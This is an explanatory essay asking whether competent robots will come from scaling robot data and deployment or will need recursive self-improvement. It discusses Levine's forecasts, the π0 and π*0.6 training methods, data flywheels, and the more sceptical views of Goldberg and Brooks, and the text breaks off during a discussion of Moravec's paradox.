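# Whether competent robots will come from scaling or need AI that improves itself

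## The question and the terms it depends on

Robots have done factory work for decades, mostly at stations that engineers arranged around them, where parts arrive in the same position, the lighting stays constant and the arm repeats one programmed movement. Kitchens, building sites and stockrooms lack this regularity. Robot learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with this problem. It replaces the programmed movement with a robot policy, a learned program that turns what a robot senses into movements. Learned policies can now fold laundry and clear tables, but they still do few tasks well in settings that people haven't prepared.

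People disagree about what will change that. Some roboticists expect more training data and wider deployment to be enough, and others expect slow progress through ordinary engineering. A third group looks to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes better AI systems, which then do that research better. This group expects such systems to speed up AI research first and solve robotics afterwards. The question is whether competent robots can be built without them.

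The answer affects when physical automation could begin. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Recursive self-improvement could cause one, but it might not, because each new advance may take more research effort than the last. If competent robots depend on recursive self-improvement, physical automation cannot begin in earnest until AI has largely automated AI research. If robots improve by ordinary means, physical automation could come before an intelligence explosion or without one.

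Physical automation also has a feedback loop. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes robots earning money that pays for more robots, which then earn more. The essay calls the result an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth of physical production once robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. It cites modelling by the research group Epoch AI in which total output starts to grow by 30% a year once a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000 to produce. That calculation assumes a robot that can replace a human worker, which is far harder than folding laundry.

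### Three levels of competence

Practical competence means doing useful physical tasks, including unfamiliar ones in unprepared places, reliably enough that people would use the robot. Robots can approach that standard gradually, and it helps to distinguish three levels.

At the first level, a robot does narrow tasks in prepared places. For example, it assembles one kind of cardboard box at a packing station or makes coffee behind one counter. Staff can control the lighting, restock the materials and step in when something jams.

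The second level is varied work in homes and workplaces that the robot has never encountered. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robot-model company Physical Intelligence, described a demanding version in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. The owner asks for dinner at six, laundry on Saturdays and a check-in about the shopping every Monday, and the robot keeps this up for six months or a year. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, report a policy that follows open-ended instructions in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, and that loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person coached it step by step. These tasks are still far less demanding than the months of household work Levine described.

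At the third level, robots can do most manual jobs, including those involved in building robots. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) write in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that, for computer chips alone, this would involve robots mining and transporting the raw materials, and building and running the factories.

The answer to the main question may differ by level. Engineers can reach the first level partly by controlling the robot's surroundings instead of improving the robot, so success there is weak evidence about the third. There is more disagreement about whether reaching the second level would also mean reaching the third. Patel argued that a machine able to run a house could do most blue-collar work. Levine gave a median estimate of about five years for the household robot but declined to estimate what share of physical labour it would cover. He expected people to widen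 the robots' scope gradually while working alongside them. The second and third levels have the same answer if Patel is right, but if he is wrong, ordinary methods might produce the household robot while mining, construction and robot assembly still require something else.

### What "requires" can mean

Taken literally, the claim that competent robots require recursive self-improvement means that such robots are impossible without it. This would be true only if there were an obstacle that human researchers could never overcome, however long they worked, and it is hard to name one. Levine told Patel that he did not think the open problems needed "profoundly, deeply different ideas", only the right synthesis of known ones. He added that synthesis can be just as difficult. His company's success depends on this view, but even a much more pessimistic roboticist could reject the literal claim.

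A more serious version of the claim is that, without recursive self-improvement, robots would become competent only after many decades. Evidence can bear on this by showing how much robots gain from added data, how quickly people can collect that data, and whether better AI could avoid the need to collect it. The blogger ameliakmichael suggests that advanced general-purpose models might build far more faithful simulations, work out robot actions from existing video, or invent new training methods. In that case, forecasts that extend today's trend in robot data would predict competent robots too late. The blogger also concedes that robots might need a lot of real-world data no matter how clever the models are, and that scaling up current robot policies might produce competent robots first, making these other methods irrelevant.

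Or recursive self-improvement might merely happen to arrive first. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research before anything else and the physical production of chips last, partly because robotics has been a slow area of AI. Chan and colleagues likewise think AI research may fall to automation before most other work, since it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and takes place inside companies that hold unmatched data on their own workflows. (Tom Davidson co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent witnesses.)

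The claim that recursive self-improvement will come before competent robots is much weaker than the claim that robots need it to become competent. Suppose AI research automates itself in 2029, and the automated researchers bring competent robots forward from 2036 to 2032. Recursive self-improvement would have come first and saved four years, but robots would have become competent without it.

### How a current robot policy works

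A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built by adding a part that outputs movements to a model already trained on images and text. One example is π0 ("pi-zero"), which Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024 and researchers still build on. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of learning across 96 robots, uses π0 as its policy.

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot model built on PaliGemma, an open-source vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. π0 takes in two or three camera images, a command in words and the current angles of the robot's joints. A vision encoder converts the images into lists of numbers in the format the language model uses for words, so one network can connect the word "napkin" with the part of the image that shows the napkin. The team added an "action expert", another 300 million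 parameters that start untrained and handle only joint angles and movements. It outputs a chunk of 50 consecutive actions, which is one second of motion at π0's top rate of 50 actions a second.

The model produces the chunk in an unusual way. A language model picks each word from a fixed list, which suits joint movements poorly because they vary continuously and dexterous work needs them to be precise. Averaging the recorded examples would not work either. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup to the left and half to the right, the average reach goes through the cup. Black and colleagues therefore used flow matching, which other researchers had used to generate images and video.

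In training, the software takes a recorded chunk A, draws random noise ε of the same size and blends the two:

A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the recorded movement. The network receives the blend along with the images, command and joint angles, and training reduces the squared error between its output v and A − ε, the direction that leads from the noise to the recording. (Black and colleagues print that difference the other way round, which does not fit their own update rule.) In use there is no recording to aim for. The policy begins with fresh noise and takes ten small steps, each of them

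A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1v

For a single joint, if the noise is 0.2 and the right movement is 1.2, v should be close to 1.0, and ten steps take the value from 0.2 to 1.2. The method avoids the cup because different noise can lead to either the left-hand reach or the right-hand one.

Longer jobs also need a planner. For clearing a table, the team used a second vision-language model to break the job into commands such as "pick up the napkin". The 2026 policy of Ai and colleagues has the same general design but is larger, with about 5 billion parameters. It adds a memory of recent video and a separate model that generates pictures of how the scene should look a little later. These pictures can show details that are hard to describe in words, such as how to grip a fridge handle.

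Robot policies borrow from the technology behind chatbots, but a better chatbot does not usually produce a better robot. As ameliakmichael points out, the vision-language models inside these policies are often small and well behind the most capable ones, yet already good enough at recognising objects and reading commands. This is a reason to doubt that rapid progress in general AI will carry over to physical work.

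### Demonstration and practice

π0 learned by imitation learning: training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the actions in recorded examples. People commonly record such examples by teleoperation, controlling the robot remotely while it logs its camera images and movements. (Companies can also use teleoperation to get the work itself done, in which case a person is still doing the job.)

Black and colleagues trained their policy in two stages. The first used about 10,000 hours of their own demonstrations, covering 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups, plus open-source recordings from other laboratories. The second stage, fine-tuning, used a smaller set of carefully chosen examples of one task, from 5 hours for the simplest task to 100 or more for the hardest. These examples contain few mistakes, so a policy trained only on them never learns to recover from one. The first-stage data includes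 many mistakes and recoveries, but training on it alone does not produce quick, fluent work.

In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) set out to overcome two well-known weaknesses of imitation. The first is that errors compound. A small slip puts the robot in a position that no demonstrator was ever in, where its next movement is likely to be worse. The second is that a policy that copies people can at best match them.

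Reinforcement learning instead uses the outcomes of the robot's own attempts. Each attempt at a task receives a score, and training favours the actions that led to better scores. Amin and colleagues run their policy on a real task, label each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes have an expert take over by teleoperation to correct a mistake. They then train a second network, a value function, to estimate from the camera images how far the robot is from finishing. An action gets a "good" label if it leaves the robot better placed than the value function had predicted. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, along with their labels, and in use it receives the "good" label as part of its input. This lets the robot learn from failures as well as successes, and it can become faster than its teachers.

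### Why a data flywheel is not recursive self-improvement

Once robots can learn from their own attempts, data from deployed robots can be used to improve them, which leads to more deployment. Roboticists call this loop a data flywheel. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a policy that is first trained on data people collected, then deployed to a fleet of robots and retrained on what they experience.

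The loop needs a way to tell success from failure. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) finds that flywheels have worked best where success is easy to check, as in grasping, where a robot can detect whether it is holding the object. For other tasks, people or learned models have to judge the outcome. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, operators labelled the outcomes and reset the scenes, but the policy learned only from the robots' own actions.

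Confusingly, the field usually calls this "self-improvement". Ghasemipour (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, uses the term for a training stage in which a fleet of robots practises tasks with little supervision. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, call their loop a "self-improving flywheel", and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats flywheels as a core route to self-improvement in robots. The robots in these loops get better at their tasks but not at robotics research, which they don't do.

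Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, put the difference into two equations, which in simplified notation read:

x′ = U(φ, x, D)

φ′ = R(φ, x, D)

Here x is what the robot has learned, D is its new experience, and φ is the improvement procedure, which determines how the system chooses data, scores attempts and updates the policy. The prime marks the next version. A flywheel applies the first equation repeatedly while φ stays as its designers left it. If a robot learning to grasp updates its policy after failed grasps, only x changes. If the system also detects that its data contains too few cases of objects slipping, rewrites its own rule for collecting data and uses the new rule from then on, φ changes too. To test whether the new rule is better, Han and colleagues would train from the same starting policy, with the same resources, under the old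 procedure and the new one.

Han and colleagues count a retained change of φ as recursive self-improvement even when the program that wrote the change never improves. But the intelligence-explosion argument depends on AI that gets better at AI research by doing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the full form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

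Some recent work falls between the flywheel and that full form. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents controlled up to eight two-armed robot stations. With some human feedback, the agents first wrote programs to reset each task and check the result. Then, without further help, they read the literature, rewrote the training code and tested their ideas on the robots, on tasks such as pushing pins into small holes. This is robotics research done by AI, and if the approach spreads, robots could improve faster without recursive self-improvement. The agents did carry written notes from the pin task to a later one, seating graphics chips in their sockets. But a policy that inserts pins cannot write code, and the experiment did not make the models behind the agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, any better at research.

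## The view that more data and deployment are enough

Levine argues for ordinary methods because he believes the remaining work is mostly a matter of combining known ideas. He told Patel that this would take an industrial effort, more like the Apollo programme than a laboratory experiment. In May 2026, Heater (2026) asked him about the shortage of robot data in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*. Levine answered that researchers often assume real-world recordings are out of reach because making them costs money and involves work they don't enjoy. He thinks making them is no harder than building a house or a bridge.

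Part of his confidence comes from an experiment he and his colleagues ran about a year before they founded Physical Intelligence. They asked 33 other robotics laboratories for their recordings, trained one model on all of them and sent it to a few of the laboratories to test. On average, it succeeded 50% more often than the models the laboratories had built for their own robots and tasks.

Other roboticists have reached similar conclusions. The essay *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* is by a researcher who used to favour hand-designed planning systems and now thinks data will solve robotics "eventually". The essay gives much of the credit to cheap recording equipment: a four-armed kit now costs about as much as a single research arm used to. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg, two of Levine's colleagues, argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that robots have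 lacked intelligence rather than good hardware. (Sequoia has invested in their company.)

Levine still thinks research is needed. He told Heater that it is a mistake to think one only has to "pump more data" into existing technology. He claims that data, deployment and research led by people will be enough to produce competent robots, without AI that automates the research.

### The forecast

In September 2025, Patel asked Levine when a robot would be able to run a house as well as a human housekeeper. Levine was reluctant to name a date because he expected robots to take on more work gradually, as coding assistants have. He said he thinks more about when the flywheel will start, by which he meant a robot doing a job people want done, doing it well enough that they use it, and learning from the experience. He hoped to see such a robot within one or two years.

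Levine said the housekeeping robot was "single-digit" years away if things went to plan and researchers were "a bit lucky" and settled some open questions. When Patel kept pressing for a number, Levine said, "I think five is a good median." So he thought the robot was about as likely to arrive after September 2030 as before. He didn't give the 25th and 75th percentiles Patel had also asked for, so we don't know how much later than 2030 he thought it could arrive.

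The first part of the forecast has held up fairly well. By February 2026 two other companies had robots running Physical Intelligence's models at customers' sites, although remote staff still stepped in when the robots got stuck. But in May 2026 Levine described his own company's deployments to Heater as "experiments". One robot assembled boxes at a chocolate factory across the street, and another made coffee for the office.

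Levine did not update the five-year figure in that interview. Heater chose not to ask for a prediction, complaining that everything in the field is always five to ten years away. Levine replied that this is about as far ahead as anyone can reasonably see.

### How the flywheel would turn

Levine acknowledged to Patel that nobody knows how much data a household robot needs. He thinks it is more useful to ask how much a company needs before its robots can do paid work, since the work will then produce more data. He told Heater that with a million robots in use, the problem would be deciding which data to throw away.

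A company would begin with a narrow job, because the narrower the job, the sooner a robot can do it. But a robot may learn all it can from a repetitive task within a few hours, so Levine looks for jobs that the robot can already do fairly well but that still go wrong in varied ways. It also helps if mistakes do little harm. A robot can drop a dish and try again, whereas a self-driving car's mistakes are often too dangerous to allow.

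When the robot fails, a person can take over and correct it. This is useful for large mistakes, but Amin and colleagues doubt that it is enough. Taking over interrupts the task, even experts don't correct consistently, and their corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed.

People can also correct a robot with words, without operating its arms. If it breaks the job down wrongly and chooses "pick up the plate" instead of "pick up the towel", someone can say so into a microphone, or watch the video later and write down the instruction the robot should have given itself. Levine's team found that this worked only once the robot had good basic skills, since telling a robot to pick up a towel doesn't help if it can't grasp one.

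The robot also practises by itself, using reinforcement learning. Levine told Patel that practice is far too slow for a robot that has learned nothing yet, so his company started with imitation. As the robot improves, its owners trust it with more tasks. A robot that makes coffee might eventually run the whole coffee shop, where it would face new problems and learn from them too.

### What practice has achieved

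Amin and colleagues tested the practice step in *π\*0.6*, using a method they call Recap. The robot loses one point for each step it takes and a large number of points if the attempt fails. The value function, V, learns to predict the points still to come, so in a position that usually leads to success V is roughly minus the number of steps left. To score an action, the method looks N steps ahead:

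advantage = V(after N steps) − N − V(now)

Suppose a half-folded shirt is estimated to be about 100 steps from finished, so V is −100. Twenty steps later the estimate is 70 steps, so V is −70. The advantage is −70 − 20 + 100 = 10, which means the robot is ten steps further along than expected. (The team rescales V to lie between −1 and 0, but the idea is the same.) Actions whose advantage exceeds a cut-off for the task get the "good" label, and human corrections always get it. After each batch of attempts, the team retrains the policy and the value function from their original general-purpose versions to stop errors from building up over several rounds.

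The tasks were folding laundry, making espresso with a commercial machine and assembling cardboard boxes. Amin and colleagues measured throughput, or successful completions per hour, and compared the practised policy with one that had learned the same task from demonstrations. Practice more than doubled throughput for espresso and for the hardest laundry item, a button-up shirt, and roughly halved the failure rate on both. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

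These gains took surprisingly few attempts. Throughput on T-shirts and shorts rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts, shared among four robots and with no human corrections. Boxes took more attempts, with each round including 600 by the robot alone and 360 in which an expert could step in. Throughput on boxes fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold one particular shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

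However, practice still depended on people to judge the attempts, reset the scenes and make the corrections. The robot also explored little beyond small variations of what it already did, an approach that works only if the first policy is already reasonable. Each task needed its own round of practice and produced its own specialist policy, so building a robot that can do general housework this way would take a lot of work.

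The successor, π0.7, removes the need for a separate policy for each task. Ai and colleagues trained it partly on recordings made while the specialists practised, including failures. They labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is used, the prompt specifies fast, high-quality work without mistakes. Ai and colleagues report that this single policy matches the specialists' success rates on the laundry, espresso and box tasks, sometimes with higher throughput. So a company can train specialists on separate tasks and then combine the results in one policy.

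Some evidence also comes from robots at work. Physical Intelligence (2026) published results from Weave, a company whose robots fold clothes in laundromats, and Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in warehouses. Weave compared two versions of the same model, one with Weave's data in its general training and one without. The version trained with the data had 42% fewer runs of missed grasps per load of laundry, and remote staff had to intervene half as often. Ultra's throughput also rose when its data was added to the general training, and one of its robots packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. When an Ultra robot gets stuck, a person steps in, and the correction becomes training data for the next model.

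This is the loop Levine describes, working at a small scale. But the figures come from the two companies themselves, and in both cases the improvement was on the job that had supplied the data. A robot that learned only from folding laundry would become very good at folding laundry, but to become a housekeeper it would need experience from one job to help with others. Physical Intelligence is at least widening the range of jobs. In October 2026 it opened a trial service that lets other companies fine-tune its models and run them on their own robots.

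### Combining skills in new ways

Levine's answer to the problem of endless new jobs is compositional generalisation, the ability to combine things learned separately in ways that don't appear in the training data. He gives the example of a language model writing a recipe in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which dictionaries use to show how single words sound. Hardly anyone writes recipes in that alphabet, but the model can because it has learned about recipes and about the alphabet.

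The same ability would greatly reduce the amount of robot data needed. A robot with 50 skills has 2,450 ways to do one and then a different one. Having people demonstrate every pair would be impractical, and real housework involves much longer sequences.

Levine told Patel that his team had seen early signs of this by accident. A laundry robot took two T-shirts out of a bin instead of one and began to fold the first. The second was in the way, so the robot threw it back into the bin. When the researchers dropped other things on the table, the robot put those back too. Another time, a shopping bag tipped over while the robot was filling it, and the robot stood it up again. Nobody had asked for recordings of either recovery. Levine suspects that someone had picked up a bag during data collection, so the movement itself may not have been new, but the robot had connected it with the right situation.

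Patel doubted that such things would happen often enough. Language models learn from the internet, which contains much that no developer thought to include, but people have to collect robot data deliberately. He pointed out that a barista also restocks the shelves and fixes the machine, and worried that companies would have to record thousands of examples of each chore. Levine replied that unexpected abilities come from recombination as well as from the variety of internet text, so a sufficiently diverse set of robot behaviours should produce them too.

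The T-shirt and bag examples support this only weakly, because both are short recoveries within a familiar job. Seven months later, Levine's own company was also much less positive about its earlier models. Ai and colleagues, including Levine, wrote in April 2026 that robot policies had so far shown little ability to recombine skills and often struggled even with instructions from their training data.

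π0.7 provides better evidence, though it is still mixed. The team had no demonstrations of the air-fryer task that the robot completed with spoken coaching. Without a coach, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. After several coached attempts, the team used the spoken instructions to train the robot's planner, and the robot could then do the task without a coach or any new teleoperation. Ai and colleagues later searched the training data and found just two of their own recordings involving an air fryer, plus some from a public dataset, none of which looked much like the new task.

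The team also had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, for which it had no laundry data. The policy succeeded as often as expert teleoperators did on their first tries with those arms. The experts averaged 375 hours of experience, but the arms were unfamiliar to them and hard to control, so the result is better evidence of transfer between robots than of how well π0.7 folds shirts.

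Ai and colleagues warn that a policy trained on all their data simply mixed together averages different strategies and does worse. The extra data helped only once they had labels for speed, quality and mistakes. This fits Levine's combination of data and research, but not the cruder idea that robots only need more recordings.

### Chatbots and the missing flywheel

If deployment leads naturally to improvement, chatbots should have shown it first. Patel pointed out that millions of people use them, yet chatbots don't seem to be learning every job in the economy from that use. Levine said that a flywheel for chatbots, in which use improves the model, was close to working and that a manual version already existed, since developers study how people use their models and then change them. The hard part is turning ordinary use into a reliable training signal.

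He thinks robots have a modest advantage here. Someone working beside a robot wants the job to succeed, so they have a reason to correct the robot. Physical mistakes are also easier to see and undo. A badly folded shirt is obvious, and the robot can fold it again, whereas a person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out.

This reply works well for shirts, but it gets weaker as robots improve. Levine told Heater about a recent kitchen test in which the robot washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away with the clean dishes. It should have washed the plate again, but anyone who looked only at the result would have seen a tidy kitchen. Levine said that basic movement was the main problem when his company started, and that judgement was now becoming the harder one. Errors of judgement are harder to spot, much like a chatbot's wrong answers, and a robot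 housekeeper that works alone all day has nobody there to notice them.

### Which kind of scale?

Levine also conceded to Patel that researchers don't yet know exactly what to scale up. He thought a company could go from ten tasks to a hundred by collecting more of the same kind of data. It is less clear what data, settings and training methods would make a robot faster, more robust and better at handling rare situations. He expected his team to work this out "pretty soon", but gave no evidence for the timing.

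By May 2026 he had a more detailed answer, telling Heater that a company should collect perhaps ten times more data, use it to find out what needs inventing next, and then scale up again. A company that scales up too early may pay people to teleoperate robots through tasks the robots could have learned by practising. The plan is sensible, but it makes the five-year forecast harder to check because the research between stages could take months or many years.

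One test supports Levine's optimism about adding tasks. In autumn 2025 Benjie Holson, a former colleague from Alphabet's robotics work, listed household jobs he expected to be hard for robots, such as making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a frying pan. Levine said his company managed almost all of them by collecting a little specialised data, with no new research.

Levine considered rare situations harder to handle. A robot may make a good sandwich nine times out of ten, he said, but drop it on the floor the tenth time and have to clean up. Because almost anything can go wrong in a real kitchen, he called the problem of handling rare situations "basically equivalent to the entirety of the AI problem".

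That is a large concession from someone who thinks the pieces are mostly known, and it gives general AI progress a bigger role than the flywheel alone would. Levine welcomes this, because robots' remaining mistakes increasingly resemble those of language models, and robotics can borrow the same solutions. For instance, he isn't sure people will have to keep correcting the robot's instructions to itself. If a better model could write those corrections during training, it could probably also give the robot the right instruction while the robot is working.

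So faster AI research could shorten Levine's timeline, though his plan doesn't depend on it and he doesn't expect it to replace real-world experience. When Patel asked whether very advanced AI could learn new physical skills entirely in simulations it had built, Levine said a system can use them to rehearse and compare possible actions, but its knowledge still has to come from the real world.

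## The view that robots will improve slowly through engineering

Like Levine, Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, who expects learning from data to eventually produce general-purpose robots. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, accepts the "bitter lesson", the AI researcher Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with enough data and computing power keep overtaking methods that experts design by hand. But he asks when general-purpose robots will arrive.

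He thinks the answer depends on closing a gap in data. By his estimate, a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model, while the largest set of robot recordings he knew of covered about one year. He doubts that the usual remedies will close the gap soon. Teleoperation produces only an hour of data for each hour of work. Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but badly for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Software can't yet recover people's exact hand movements from two-dimensional online video.

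The remaining source of data is robots already at work. Factories have thousands of them, but most repeat one movement all day, so even if their owners saved the data, it would have little variety. General-purpose robots would produce much better data, but they don't exist yet. Goldberg proposes starting with a job in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings stay much the same, and using conventional engineering to make a robot good enough to sell.

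He uses the term conventional engineering for methods based on geometry and physics, which engineers can fully understand and often guarantee. Inverse kinematics calculates the joint angles that will put a gripper at a chosen point, and motion planning finds a path to that point. A learned model might choose where a suction cup should grip a parcel, and these methods would then work out how to move the arm there. π0, by contrast, uses a single network to turn camera images into movements. Failures are easier to trace in a system with separate parts, and engineers can replace any part when a better one becomes available.

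### Ambi's parcel sorters

Goldberg's main example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines sort parcels in postal and warehouse facilities. The machines work by themselves, but a few times an hour they drop a parcel and a person helps. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years' worth of robot data. If those are years of round-the-clock operation, each machine handled a little over 500 parcels an hour on average, and a few drops an hour would mean it dropped roughly 1% or less of them. Ambi also uses the data for machines that stack parcels, which Goldberg considers a very different skill.

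This is the same kind of flywheel that Levine wants, and Ambi was running one before Levine's company existed. It is also slow, since Ambi collected only about five and a half years of data per calendar year. Even if Ambi doubled that rate every year, it would need more than 13 years to reach 100,000 years of data, all of it about parcels. Goldberg's plan therefore depends on many companies doing the same for many kinds of work, and he gives no schedule for that.

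In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive in two years, in five "or even 10 years", and that the jobs of plumbers, electricians and other skilled tradespeople were safe for a long time. In the same month, Levine gave his median estimate of five years for the household robot. Their timelines differ by at least a factor of two, but both want to put robots into narrow jobs and let them learn from the work.

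### The *Science Robotics* debate

The journal *Science Robotics* published Goldberg's editorial in August 2025 alongside a debate titled "Data will solve robotics and automation: True or false?" Roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and elsewhere set out the two positions. Goldberg told The Robot Report that the two camps were in the middle of a paradigm shift.

The data camp believes that robots no longer need hand-built models of the world, and that enough data will produce fully functional humanoids. It mainly relies on Sutton's argument that learning has already overtaken expert design in speech, vision and language. Goldberg says this camp includes many younger researchers, as well as investors, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The engineering camp uses physics, mathematics and models of the robot's environment. Goldberg argues for using these tools because customers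 won't buy an unreliable robot, and a robot nobody buys collects no data. He thinks most roboticists still belong to the engineering camp, but cites no survey.

Goldberg expects learning to win eventually, and Levine wants more research as well as more data, so neither fits the slogans very well. In practice, they disagree about whether learned policies can become reliable enough for paid work without much conventional engineering around them. Since the debate, Weave and Ultra have put Physical Intelligence's models to work in laundromats and warehouses, which suggests that learned policies sometimes can, though remote staff still help the robots when they fail. On the other side, Goldberg cites Ambi and Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, as companies that combine learning with engineering. He knows Ambi from the inside, but says only that he has "been told" this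 about Waymo.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and began building humanoid robots in 1992. He thinks people who expect more data to make robots competent have misread their favourite precedents, which are speech, images and text. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argues that learning succeeded in those areas because engineers had first worked out how to present the right data to the learning system.

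Speech recognition typically begins with software that cuts the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands. These methods go back to telephone engineers, who had to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Image recognition advanced quickly with networks that treat a cat in the corner of a picture the same way as a cat in the middle, a design inspired by studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text already broken into words and pieces of words. In all these cases, people had long known how to record the signal and send it to someone else who could understand it, but nobody knows how to do that with touch.

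Brooks directs the argument at Figure and Tesla, which plan to train humanoids mainly on video of people doing tasks. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick up objects. The video shows where the fingers go but does not directly record how hard they press or whether an object has started to slip.

He illustrates how much touch matters with a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When she tries again with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round and takes four times as long.

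Brooks also thinks the companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. A robot policy maps sensor readings directly to the next movement, whereas he suspects that people follow a plan for the whole manoeuvre and use touch to adjust it. (The planners used with π0 and its successors leave the finger movements to the policy.) By his rule of thumb, the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

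The match experiment only partly supports him. The woman did light the match, so fingertip sensation was not strictly necessary. But she could still feel the rest of her hand, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips. The task might be much harder to learn for a robot that has never had a sense of touch.

Results from actual robots are harder for Brooks to explain. π0 has no touch input, yet policies built on the same approach can fold laundry and make espresso. These policies train on teleoperation and practice, so they can learn that a certain grip tends to fail. His argument against training on video is therefore much stronger against Figure and Tesla than against Physical Intelligence.

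Brooks argued, following his colleague Benjie Holson, that laundry is a relatively easy task for robots because towels and T-shirts need little force, can be held with a simple pinch, and tolerate errors of one to three centimetres. He cited Holson's list of hard household jobs, which included cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand, as a test that humanoids would struggle with. Eight months later, Levine claimed success at almost all of the jobs. The evidence is his company's own demonstrations, and Brooks had already remarked that it would be easy to think of another fifteen or thirty tasks, but the list was expected to remain difficult for longer than eight months.

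### Brooks's dates

In January 2018, Brooks published a set of predictions with dates attached, and he has graded them every year since. In summer 2026 he reviewed the remaining ones in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Capability | Date predicted in 2018 | Brooks's view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Still open |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | Expensive product from 2030, affordable one from 2035 | Both dates in danger, since no laboratory has demonstrated it |
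| Physical help for elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 | Much later than 2028 |
| Carrying a parcel from the van into the house | Not before 2028 | A lot later than 2028 |

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He allows that it could improve markedly by then, because he considers it even worse than that now. The progress he has seen since 2018 is mostly in suction grippers, which have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles.

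Brooks says his record is good and that, if anything, he has been too optimistic. But a prediction such as "not before 2028" is wrong only if the event happens earlier, so a forecaster who makes many of them will look accurate whenever progress is slow. He also grades his own predictions generously. In 2018 he said that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", but he declined to call his prediction wrong because people still help the cars remotely.

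His dates are also compatible with a lot of useful automation. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, a talk from September 2025, Brooks called this a golden age for putting robots to work, because computing power is abundant and parts developed for phones and electric scooters are cheap. He expects many specialised machines with wheels, simple grippers or suction cups, which companies will still call humanoids. (His own company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why it doesn't build humanoids.) A household robot might do a lot of useful work without human-like hands, though perhaps not lift a frail person out of bed, so Brooks could be right about dexterity even if Levine's housekeeper arrives on time.

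### Moravec's paradox

Both optimists and pessimists about robots appeal to an observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, now known as Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He explained this by evolution. Animals have had about a billion years to become good at sensing and moving, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, so people are still bad at reasoning and find it hard.

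*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) uses this to forecast which jobs AI will automate first. Erdil begins with how much information evolution could have passed on through genes. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, and recording their strengths would take about 100 terabytes, but the human genome holds less than one gigabyte, so evolution can't have specified each connection. Erdil infers that it shaped the brain's general layout and its ways of learning, and that each person learns the rest during life.

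He then compares this learning with the training of AI systems. The brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and a person has lived about a billion seconds by age 30, for a total of 10²³ to 10²⁵ calculations. Erdil estimates that leading AI systems already use more computation than that, and far more data. So where people still do better, they must have better algorithms.

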